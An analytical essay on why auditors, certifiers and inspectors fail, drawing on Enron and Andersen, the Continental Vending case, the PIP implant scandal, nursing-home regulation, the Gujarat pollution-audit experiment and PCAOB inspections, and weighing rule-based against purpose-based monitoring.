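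Carl Bass belonged to the Professional Standards Group, Andersen's internal experts on accounting rules. Early in 2001, Andersen agreed to Enron's request to take him off Enron matters. A colleague, John Stewart, later testified that this was a "defining moment" in the group's relationship with Enron and that he was upset the firm had agreed. Bass said he still gave some advice on Enron afterwards, but any colleague could see that Enron had got him removed. Enron's staff expected to have this kind of influence. When a junior Andersen accountant in London blocked a plan in 1999, an Enron lawyer wondered in an email whether that person would still have a job in January, and added that "very few people here are betting on that".

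Andersen's files also contain two versions of one memo. In December 2000, when two of the Raptors could not cover their debts, Enron had all four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days to avoid reporting a loss. Andersen's local team agreed to this and recorded in the original memo that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. The amended version, dated 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced its losses, states that the Chicago partners had advised that the arrangement was not allowed.

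Andersen had partners who knew about the problems and did not depend on Enron, but they could not refuse on the firm's behalf because Andersen let the team that served Enron overrule them.

### Andersen's defence

Andersen argued that Enron had withheld information from it. This is plausible for Chewco, since several Enron employees claimed not to remember the collateral and Batson accepted that officers had deceived Andersen in numerous instances. But Andersen knew in 1997 that $11.4 million of Chewco's equity had come from a large bank, and its papers show that it traced the payment from JEDI that funded the collateral. Asking one more question might have revealed the truth. Batson thought a court could find that Andersen had overlooked obvious risks of deception. The defence is weaker still for the Rhythms entity, where Andersen admitted its own mistake, and for the booking of the Raptors'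 notes.

Andersen also objected that the Powers committee served Enron's board, which had every reason to blame the auditor. The committee did have a conflict of interest, because the board had created it and one of its three members, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that recommended the Raptors. Winokur took no part in the sections on the board, which conclude that it failed in its duties. The Powers committee also lacked Andersen's side of the story, largely because Andersen would not let it interview the relevant staff or copy the audit papers. Its harsher remarks on what Andersen understood therefore call for caution. The later investigators, who did not work for the board, also found serious failings. Batson concluded that a court could find that Andersen had been negligent and had knowingly helped Enron's officers to breach their duties. He noted, however, that Andersen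 might reduce or defeat the claims by pointing to the officers' own wrongdoing.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies. Neither the jury nor the Supreme Court had to decide whether Andersen's audits were any good.

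### Lawyers, banks, rating agencies and analysts

Enron's main law firm, Vinson & Elkins, worked on about 66 of its special purpose deals and earned $42.8 million from Enron in 2000. Andersen required legal opinions before it would approve the accounting for certain asset sales. According to Batson, the lawyers knew that some of their opinions did not address the critical issues and that Andersen was relying on them anyway. Enron's directors relied on both firms. Each adviser could point to another's approval, and an outsider who counted the approvals would have thought the deals much safer than they were.

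Bankers at Merrill Lynch and Citigroup recognised that deals with Enron could damage their reputations, but both banks took part. In a note about one deal, a Merrill Lynch employee mentioned the risk of being seen to "aid/abet Enron income stmt. manipulation". A Citigroup executive called the accounting for another deal "aggressive" and warned of damage if it became public.

The rating agencies had less information. Analysts at Standard & Poor's told Batson that, after talking to Enron, they had believed the prepay loans were asset sales. The agencies cut Enron's rating to below investment grade only in November 2001, after the losses were public. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, a Senate committee examined the failure of several bodies, including the rating agencies, Wall Street analysts and the SEC, to detect or expose the wrongdoing. Yet in March 2001 Bethany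 McLean, a *Fortune* journalist whose approval Enron did not need, published an article questioning its opaque accounts.

### Coffee's two explanations

In 2002 John Coffee offered two explanations for why gatekeepers had failed in the late 1990s. The first is that they faced less legal risk. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits against those who aid a securities fraud, and in 1995 Congress made fraud suits harder to bring and usually limited each defendant to its own share of the damages. Meanwhile, auditors were earning more from consulting. The second explanation is the stock-market bubble. When prices keep rising, investors stop caring who has vouched for a company, so gatekeepers have much less reason to protect their reputations by staying honest.

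The first explanation fits the rise of about 80% in Andersen's fees between 1998 and 2000. It also fits the February 2001 meeting, where partners listed the dangers of keeping Enron as a client and concluded that they could manage them. But it does not explain why Neuhausen and Duncan, who worked for the same firm under the same law, saw Fastow's partnership so differently. Duncan's position, unlike that of the standards group, depended on Enron, which points to the conflict between a partner's incentives and the firm's.

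The bubble explains the Raptors well, because they needed a rising share price to work. Andersen also became stricter as Enron's shares fell. Lord Wakeham, an Enron director, told Senate staff that he was shocked when Andersen began to repudiate its earlier advice in 2001. But Enron set up Chewco in 1997, before the height of the bubble, and Chewco's flaw had nothing to do with share prices. Andersen's partners also voted to keep Enron as a client almost a year after technology shares had begun to collapse. The bubble may be a better explanation for investors' lack of scrutiny than for Andersen's willingness to approve Enron's accounting.

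A comparison with Aquila, another energy company that Andersen audited, casts some doubt on both explanations. Aquila described its prepay transactions in a December 2000 filing. Andersen proposed a similar disclosure to Enron, but Enron refused. Both companies had the same auditor and operated under the same law and in the same market. This is only one pair of companies, and Aquila's managers may have been more willing to disclose. But the comparison suggests that Andersen let the client decide when the client was determined to refuse.

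### What the prosecutions left alone

Prosecutors later won guilty pleas from or convictions of several Enron executives, including Fastow and the former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling. The prosecutors concentrated on lies to investors, secret promises and self-dealing. McBarnet objects that this strategy did not directly address creative compliance. A fraud trial requires a false statement or a concealed fact, and there were many of both at Enron, so the prosecutors had little need to test the devices that would have kept debt off the books without any lie.

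The trials may still have made such devices less attractive. Executives who saw others go to prison may avoid similar schemes, even if a lawyer calls them legal, and auditors who remember Andersen may refuse to sign off on them. But a careful executive could also conclude that Enron's mistake was sloppy work. Chewco fell short of the 3% test by $6.6 million on a deal worth $383 million. If Enron had found a genuine outsider to risk that sum and control the partnership, it could have kept more than $500 million of debt off its balance sheet each year without giving prosecutors a case on that count.

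## What the monitor is asked to certify

If Chewco had had a genuine outside owner, an honest auditor who checked only the 3% rule would have had to approve it. More independence, courage or access to documents would not have changed that. Anyone who instructs a monitor, human or AI, therefore has to decide whether it should judge conduct by the rule or by the rule's purpose.

### The footnote in the Continental accounts

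Judge Friendly (1969), in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Carl J. Simon*, describes how Harold Roth, the president of Continental Vending Machine Corporation, used the company's money to finance his stock market dealings. Continental lent the money to an affiliate that Roth ran, Valley Commercial Corporation, and Valley lent it to Roth. By 15 February 1963, when the auditors certified Continental's accounts for the previous financial year, Valley owed Continental $3.9 million. Valley could not repay it because Roth could not repay Valley.

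The auditors, three accountants at Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, knew this and agreed to certify the accounts if Roth provided security for the debt. A footnote then described the debt to shareholders as backed by "certain marketable securities" worth more than the net amount owed. It did not disclose that Valley had lent the money to Roth, or that about 80 per cent of the securities were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose their value if Continental failed.

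The word "net" was also misleading. The auditors had subtracted about $1 million that Continental owed Valley, but the debts could not cancel out because Valley had pledged Continental's promissory notes to two banks. The auditors valued the securities at $2.98 million, though ten days later they were worth $395,000. Even that $2.98 million just covered the net figure and was more than $900,000 short of the real debt.

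At the auditors' criminal trial, eight leading accountants testified for the defence that, apart from the subtraction, the footnote was consistent with accepted accounting principles. Seven of them thought it inappropriate to reveal Roth's borrowing, because a balance sheet should describe the company under audit and not what its borrowers do with their money. The defence asked the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the accounts were unfair by the profession's own principles. The judge refused and told the jurors to decide whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented Continental's position. He said they should treat compliance with accepted principles as persuasive but not conclusive evidence, and they convicted all three auditors.

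The appeals court upheld the convictions. Friendly wrote that an auditor's certificate must at least imply that, as far as the auditor knows, insiders have not looted the company. Otherwise the public's reliance on it would be "a snare and a delusion".

On the jury's view of the facts, the three defendants were not honest monitors, so the eight experts illustrate the problem better. They had no part in the audit, and Friendly admitted that the government's accounting witnesses hardly compared with them in experience or eminence. The experts would still have accepted most of the footnote, because they were considering whether any principle required the auditors to say more. They may have had a professional interest in the answer, since a conviction would expose all auditors to more risk. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (1969) filed a brief supporting the defendants'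 petition to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

Friendly qualified the decision by saying that jurors need not accept the experts' view "at least" where the experts could not cite specific rules and were relying on an auditor's honest judgement. An auditor who can cite a precise rule that permits the treatment has a stronger defence, and creative compliance is designed to provide that defence.

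American auditors also continued to certify that accounts were "presented fairly in conformity with generally accepted accounting principles". This could mean either that the accounts were fair and also followed the principles, or that they were fair because they followed them. Burton (1975), then chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was still lecturing on the phrase more than five years after the Simon decision.

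### True and fair

British company law more clearly puts a fair picture of the company ahead of compliance with specific rules. Accounts must give a "true and fair view" of the company. If following a specific provision of the Companies Act would prevent this in special circumstances, the directors must depart from that provision and explain in a note what they did, why, and what effect it had. This duty is called the true and fair override.

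An auditor could therefore have accepted that an orphan subsidiary fell outside the statutory definition and still objected that leaving out its debts gave a false picture. But the directors could reply that there was nothing special about a company that failed to meet the definition. The auditor would then have had to defend a personal judgement against a client holding a legal opinion, a kind of dispute that even the Financial Reporting Review Panel avoided.

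Companies can also appeal to substance when it suits them, as the directors in the Argyll case did to include in the group accounts a company they did not yet own. The override can also become routine. For many years its main use was to let property companies follow an accounting standard that prohibited depreciation of investment properties, although the Act required it. In such cases the auditor was following another rule, with a standard note attached.

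### How auditors respond to structured deals

Under a precise rule in an American accounting standard, a company that leased an asset for 75 per cent or more of the asset's estimated life had to treat it much as if it had bought it, and show the debt. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet therefore had a reason to sign a lease for 74 per cent.

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, studied what auditors do about such deals. They asked 253 auditors from one of the five largest accounting firms to recall clients who had tried to manage their earnings, which means steering reported profit towards the figure managers want. The auditors described 515 attempts and said they made the client adjust the accounts in 44 per cent of them. In another 17 per cent, they let the accounts stand because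 they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong.

Managers were more likely to try to manage earnings through a specially structured transaction when the accounting standard was precise, and auditors were less likely to demand an adjustment in those cases. Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, adds that auditors were usually reluctant to argue "substance over form" with a client who had clearly met precise criteria, even when the standard warned that the criteria did not apply in all circumstances.

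Precise rules did help auditors against clients who had not structured their transactions. The auditors often said these clients seemed unaware of the rule, and an explicit prohibition puts the auditor in a strong position. A precise rule therefore favours whoever has prepared for it, and a client planning a sham prepares well. Auditors reported few structured attempts when the standard was vague. Nelson suggests managers saw less point in paying to restructure a deal when they could not be sure the auditor would accept the result.

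The survey relies on the recollections of auditors at a single firm and covers only the attempts they recognised. Schemes that looked like ordinary business would be missing, so the survey may understate how many shams get through. It also compares situations that may differ in other ways, since standards tend to be precise for transactions that are easy to define, such as leases.

A stricter rule does not necessarily solve the problem, because people can also interpret the facts in their favor. In an experiment by Cuccia and colleagues that Nelson reviews, professional tax preparers held to a stricter standard interpreted the evidence more generously, and their decisions were as aggressive as before.

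### Certifying the factory's procedures

An overseer may ask a monitor to certify a procedure instead of a result. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. European law required implant makers to hire a "notified body", a government-authorised private certifier. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to assess its design documents and its quality system (its procedures for controlling production), and to visit regularly to check that PIP was following those procedures.

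TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or inspect PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence of the unapproved gel before the visits. French regulators discovered the gel in 2010, after reports that implants were rupturing unusually often.

PIP broke the rules and lied about it, which was fraud rather than creative compliance. But the limits of the certifier's task made the fraud easier, because a factory can have excellent written procedures for handling approved gel and still put something else in the implants.

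Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland and argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the deception. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts were divided. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court cleared it in 2015, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent in a case brought by other patients.

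The European court's reading of the law is defensible, but a duty that begins only when evidence appears is weak if the certifier's routine work is unlikely to uncover any. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices changed that work by requiring certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product or the production process during those visits.

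### Making work auditable

Michael Power, a professor of accounting in London, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that this kind of checking had spread far beyond company accounts. From the 1980s, British hospitals, schools and universities faced more and more audits. Auditors could not watch all the teaching or nursing, so they increasingly examined each organisation's internal control systems. This required the organisation to set measurable targets and keep records.

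Power thought that auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organisation might create separate paperwork to satisfy the auditors while the real work went on much as before. Or the audit might change the work itself, as staff came to value what they could document over what they were there to do. Power also observed that a failed audit seldom discredits auditing, because people usually respond to a scandal by calling for more auditing.

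*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) explains that if inspectors judge an American nursing home's social activities by counting the residents who attend, the home wheels in droves of sleeping residents, which raises the score and makes the activities worse for everybody else. In New York, evaluators tested a procedure in which inspectors were to judge from the medical chart whether a pressure sore was healing. One inspector watched the staff treat the resident and found the care inadequate and the sore getting worse. The evaluators classed this as an error because the procedure called only for a review of the chart.

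Auditors can also treat their own checks as formalities. In an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, which Nelson also reviews, auditors thought a decision was easier to justify if they had consulted another partner, regardless of how closely they followed the advice.

Power's critique is strong, but records made for checking also help to catch people. Braithwaite and colleagues report that staff at one nursing home claimed residents had arrived with their pressure sores, but hospital admission records showed otherwise. The Continental auditors' own files helped to convict them. In 1958 a colleague had written that Continental's payments to Valley "appeared to be for no other purpose than to provide Valley with cash". The accounts also showed that Valley's debt tended to fall before each financial year ended and rise again afterwards. PIP's invoices might also have exposed the company if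 anyone had compared them with its production.

The most useful of these records were those the suspect had not written, or had written for another reason. A nursing home controls its own care plans but not the hospital's admission notes. PIP could easily rewrite its quality manual, but faking a supplier's records of gel sales would have been harder. A monitor can therefore learn a lot from documents if it may choose which ones to compare, but much less if it is told only to confirm that the required documents exist.

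### Thirty-one standards or five hundred rules

The usual objection to judging by purpose is that every monitor will judge differently. Braithwaite and Braithwaite, who were comparing nursing home regulation in Australia and the United States, expected this when Australia introduced 31 broad standards in 1987. One required a "homelike environment", and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. American homes, by contrast, had to follow more than 500 federal rules by 1986, and many states added hundreds more. The researchers admit that the Australian standards embarrassed them.

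They tested the standards on a sample of 50 Australian nursing homes, only one of which refused to take part. While a government team of two or three inspectors examined a home, an experienced nurse inspected it separately and did not discuss the standards with them. The team and the nurse then each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The table compares the results with those of American studies. A coefficient of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

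| Inspections compared | Basis for judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: 50 homes, team and separate nurse at the same time | 31 broad standards | Coefficient of 0.93 for total scores, and 0.96 after they conferred |
| Wisconsin: 20 homes, state team and then federal team about a month later | Detailed regulations | Both teams cited 8 per cent of the 437 faults |
| Tennessee: 21 homes, two state teams a day apart | Detailed regulations | Second team cited 25 per cent of the regulations that the first had cited |
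| New York and Massachusetts: 13 homes, two teams at the same time | Detailed regulations | Both teams cited 58 per cent of the faults |
| Wisconsin: 9 homes, pairs of nursing-home professionals | 11 criteria of quality | Average coefficient of 0.78 |

Even on the "homelike environment" standard, the team and the nurse gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes before they conferred.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite attribute the difference mainly to the number of rules, since nobody can check a thousand regulations in a few days. American inspectors looked for problems, searched the rulebook for regulations to cite, and marked the rest as met without considering them. One inspector said they used a tenth of the rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. The rules inspectors remembered depended partly on their profession, so a team with a pharmacist found pharmacy faults. Australian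 teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one, list the evidence for and against each, and go back for more if they had too little.

The other reason is that inspectors agreed more easily about residents' experience than about abstract definitions. For example, two inspectors can agree on whether a home's residents like their meals, even if they may never agree on what good food is. An American inspector in Chicago found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which broke a regulation. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either of them would have caused distress, so he ignored the breach but warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it. An inspector judging only what was best for the two residents would not have faced this conflict.

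The figures make the comparison look clearer than it is. A coefficient for total scores is an easier test to pass than the overlap between individual faults, because two inspectors can reach the same total while disagreeing about the details. With hundreds of rules, inspectors can also notice the same problem and cite it under different headings. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept this but reply that a home punished under an arbitrary heading still has reason to complain. Teams that visit on different days may also see different things, but in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more faults, even though the home had had time to fix them. The last row of the table shows that professionals could judge American homes fairly consistently when they used a short list.

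The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. Its samples were small, and it compared Australian inspectors only with others in the same state, although the researchers' fieldwork suggested serious inconsistency between states.

Inspectors can be consistent and still be wrong. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines, and often found errors in 10 per cent of cases or more. Australian inspectors reliably missed such errors on their first visit. The Australian inspectors also checked residents' control of their own money by asking about the home's system and talking to residents and visitors, which would not necessarily reveal a careful theft. Braithwaite and Braithwaite conclude that the Australian visits were good at finding problems that "shallow digging" could expose. A broad standard allows inspectors to follow a suspicion, but someone still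 has to check systematically for problems such as medication errors.

### The price of judging by purpose

A monitor with a broad mandate has more discretion, which makes its decisions harder to predict. The Simon jury at first reported a deadlock, and the trial judge said he would have taken a more lenient view himself. If the auditors had asked the eight experts about the footnote beforehand, most would probably have said that it need not mention Roth's borrowing. One can reasonably object to putting people on criminal trial over a standard that eminent members of their profession read differently. The objection is weaker in this case, because the jury found that the defendants had knowingly misled investors. It is stronger for an auditor whose honest judgement turns out badly, because jurors often judge auditors with hindsight, as *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase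 Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?* notes.

Broad terms also cause disputes. Audit managers in a study that Nelson cites assigned quite different probabilities to terms such as "probable", which accounting standards use to set when a company must record an expected loss. But in the experiments in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, chief financial officers agreed more, and were less likely to report aggressively, under a less precise standard. Preparation probably also helped make the Australian inspectors consistent. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, and 93 per cent of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on them.

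Auditors who fear blame for their own judgement may look for a new rule to rely on instead. Boyle finds that less precise standards give auditors an incentive to follow industry norms, because managers think better of an audit that follows them. If every company in an industry uses the same misleading treatment, an auditor who follows the norm is back to checking formal compliance.

Discretion also lets a monitor favour some clients. Nelson and colleagues found that auditors were more likely to demand adjustments from small clients than from large ones. A monitor who wants to please an important client can do so more safely under a broad mandate, because an opinion that accounts are "fair" is harder to disprove than a claim that they meet a numerical test. Andersen might have called Enron's accounts fair whatever the wording of its mandate.

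Detailed rules do not remove this danger. American nursing-home inspectors could write up the same problem as one fault, several or none, and choose a heading that made it a repeat offence or one with no real consequences. Braithwaite and Braithwaite found that inspectors sometimes decided according to how hard the home seemed to be trying. That may have been sensible, but the long list of rules made it look as if they had no choice.

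A monitor can make its discretion easier to challenge by giving reasons, as British directors must when they depart from the Companies Act. Australian inspectors had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. If the home appealed against enforcement, a review panel saw the team's list of evidence for and against each standard. This took a lot of work. Until 1990 the teams also had to justify all 31 ratings in a written report, which often ran to more than 50 pages. The government then let them group their reasons under seven objectives, which cut the reports to about ten pages.

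## Who chooses, pays and checks the monitor

A government inspector loses nothing by giving a nursing home a bad rating. Most auditors and certifiers have more at stake, because the firm they check chooses them, pays them and can replace them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment in India that tested what happens when the firm loses those powers.

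### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to send a yearly environmental audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. The plants in the study hired private audit firms, whose staff were supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases. As safeguards, the board recertified auditors every two years and could bar any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

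Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, auditors were presumably inventing some of the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random and changed four things:

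- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements, called backchecks, were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

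The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers ran backchecks at some of these plants too, without rewarding or punishing anyone for the results.

| | Plant hires its own auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

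Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of dust readings above the limit, while the backchecks found 59 per cent above it. The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors did. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, and some may have cleaned up for the day, but that would not explain why auditors reported fewer very low readings. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention, whether the plant was dirty or clean.

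The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant if the plant was in the reformed group. This counts against the idea that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. It also counts against the idea that better-paid firms could afford to be more careful, since the extra money would have helped all of their work. The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare these firms' reports directly with backchecks, because there were far fewer such pairs and the difference could be due to chance. Still, the most likely explanation is that the firms knew how to audit honestly and did so where they had an incentive to.

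About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. This is a substantial difference, because for one common measure of organic pollution, a fifth of a standard deviation was more than the entire legal limit at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

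Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The board seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for pollution slightly over the limit, but usually did when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up even if they stayed over the limit, so the reform served the purpose of the limits more than it improved formal compliance.

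### Why the parts belong together

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Every plant in the reformed group got all of them, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. There are also good reasons to think that each would fail alone:

- **Higher fees:** without backchecks, an auditor could keep the extra money, or hand some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing readings.
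- **Backchecks:** if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.
- **Random assignment:** if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, auditors would still cut corners.
- **A central pool:** if plants could choose whom the pool paid, they would still shop for a favourable auditor.

Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change that year might explain the jump.

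The board approved a similar reform in 2012 but only put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. The new scheme included random allocation, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers could begin to collude with auditors over a longer period, so it is uncertain whether the audits will stay honest.

### Auditors who believe what they sign

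The auditors in Gujarat probably knew that they were lying. In a 2002 article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that most bad audits result from unconscious bias instead. Accountants, like other people, tend to discount evidence against a conclusion they want to reach. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman had already drawn on experiments in which people who were supposed to be impartial unintentionally favoured one side. Company accounts leave plenty of room for such bias because they depend on judgements, such as how much of a doubtful debt a customer will repay.

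If the bias is unconscious, several popular remedies look weak. Penalties do little to deter people who don't think they are doing anything wrong. Stricter standards may not help either, because very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement. The tax preparers who read the evidence more generously under a stricter standard fit this prediction. According to the accountant James Martin's summary of the 2002 article, telling investors about a conflict of interest could even make the auditor more biased. The article proposed removing the incentives that create the bias.

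The Gujarat experiment supports that answer but does not test the psychology behind it. An auditor who reports a reading without taking it is not showing unconscious bias, and an honest but biased auditor would be unlikely to report so many readings just below the limit. A pollutant's concentration also leaves little room for interpretation. The experiment therefore shows that deliberate misreporting responds to incentives, but provides little evidence on whether sincere bias would too.

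Random assignment and a fixed fee should help with both, since an auditor who cannot lose the client has less reason, conscious or not, to please it. The accuracy bonus worked in Gujarat because the researchers could compare each report with a second measurement. It is less likely to work where the facts are ambiguous, because there may be no agreed answer to compare the report with.

### What a backcheck cannot measure

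A backcheck requires a quantity that someone else can measure again, soon afterwards and in the same way. Many purposes cannot be measured like this. Two inspectors can agree that a nursing home is homelike and both be wrong, and taking another sample cannot show whether a company's accounts give a fair picture.

Even a good backcheck only tests the quantity the rule limits. Gujarat limits the concentration of pollutants in wastewater, so a plant could in principle comply by diluting its waste with clean water while discharging the same amount of pollution. The auditor and the backchecker would both truthfully report a low reading. Duflo and colleagues found that the volume of wastewater had not changed, so the plants were discharging less pollution. But establishing this took a separate measurement, which nobody would think to make without first asking how a plant might cheat the limit.

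Credit ratings suffer from both problems. Rating agencies grade bonds and similar securities by how likely investors are to be repaid, and the issuer usually pays for the grade. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Any difference in the agencies' methods would not by itself explain this pattern.

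Griffin and Tang (2011), also cited there, studied a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by a pool of loans or bonds). The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Like Andersen, the agency employed people who could see the problem but did not have the final say.

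Changing who pays would reduce this conflict, but issuers could still design securities to fit a rating model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave issuers access to their models for these securities, so issuers could adjust a pool of loans until it just earned the grade they wanted. Suppose a model accepts a pool of mortgages if the borrowers' average credit score is at least 700. An issuer can fill half the pool with borrowers who score 780 and half with borrowers who score 620. The average is 700, but the pool may be much riskier than one in which every borrower scores 700, because defaults can rise steeply at low scores. An honest rater using this model would approve the pool whether issuers or investors paid the fee, and a backcheck would only confirm the average.

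### American auditors after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron's collapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Barriers to Corporate Fraud* explains that the Act requires a committee made up entirely of independent directors to hire, oversee and pay a public company's auditor. This takes the decision away from the managers whose figures are being audited. But the money still comes from the company, and Enron's own audit committee had consisted entirely of independent directors.

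The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. This removes one reason to please a client but leaves another, the audit fee, and most of what Enron paid Andersen was for work connected with its accounts.

Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of it. An auditor who must leave anyway has less future income to protect, and a successor may expose its mistakes. However, a new auditor needs time to learn a complicated company's books. Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but auditors still falsified more than a quarter of the readings. Rotation alone may have only a limited effect, because a plant that must change auditors can choose another lenient one.

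The most important change was a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before 2002, audit firms had reviewed one another's work. The board registers the firms, inspects their audits and can fine them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board, an arrangement similar to Gujarat's central pool, but American companies still pay their own auditors.

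Unlike a backcheck, a PCAOB inspection mainly examines whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Aobdia notes that inspectors can fault an audit for poor work even if the company's accounts contain no errors. This makes sense because an auditor who guesses correctly one year may guess wrongly the next. But, like a negligence rule, judging the auditor's work this way also gives audit firms a reason to improve their files.

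### Did inspections improve audits?

The evidence is fairly encouraging. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) measured how strongly share prices react when a company's profits differ from expectations, since investors should react more strongly if they trust the figures more. Inspections began at different times for different auditors, which let the researchers separate their effect from that of other events. Reactions became significantly stronger after inspections began, mostly at profitable companies. The increase was at least as large at companies exempt from the Act's separate rule on auditing internal controls, so that rule does not explain it.

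Two of the study's three authors disclose that they held positions with the PCAOB. A more basic limitation is that the study measures investors' trust, which could be mistaken. Investors might trust audited figures more simply because a new regulator exists.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* examines audits more directly. Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States also need an auditor subject to the board, but some governments do not let its inspectors in. Compared with auditors the board could not inspect, those it could inspect issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no such differences before inspections began. The extra warnings might only show that auditors were protecting themselves, but that explains the lower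 level of manipulation less easily.

Inspections can also miss a problem for years. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* describes how auditors issued fewer and fewer adverse opinions on companies' internal controls between 2005 and 2009, while more companies that had seriously misstated their accounts received clean ones. The PCAOB did not tell its inspectors to look harder at the evidence behind these opinions until 2010.

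### The regulator in 2026

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest firms. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, based on figures in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
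| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the value of the American stock market. Their combined rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent in one year. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

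George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that better audits explain all of the Big Four's improvement. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the odds that chance explains it at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. He suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Audit firms can challenge a draft report. The board finished Ernst & Young's report two months after Deloitte's and KPMG's, although it had dated all four firms' reports together the year before.

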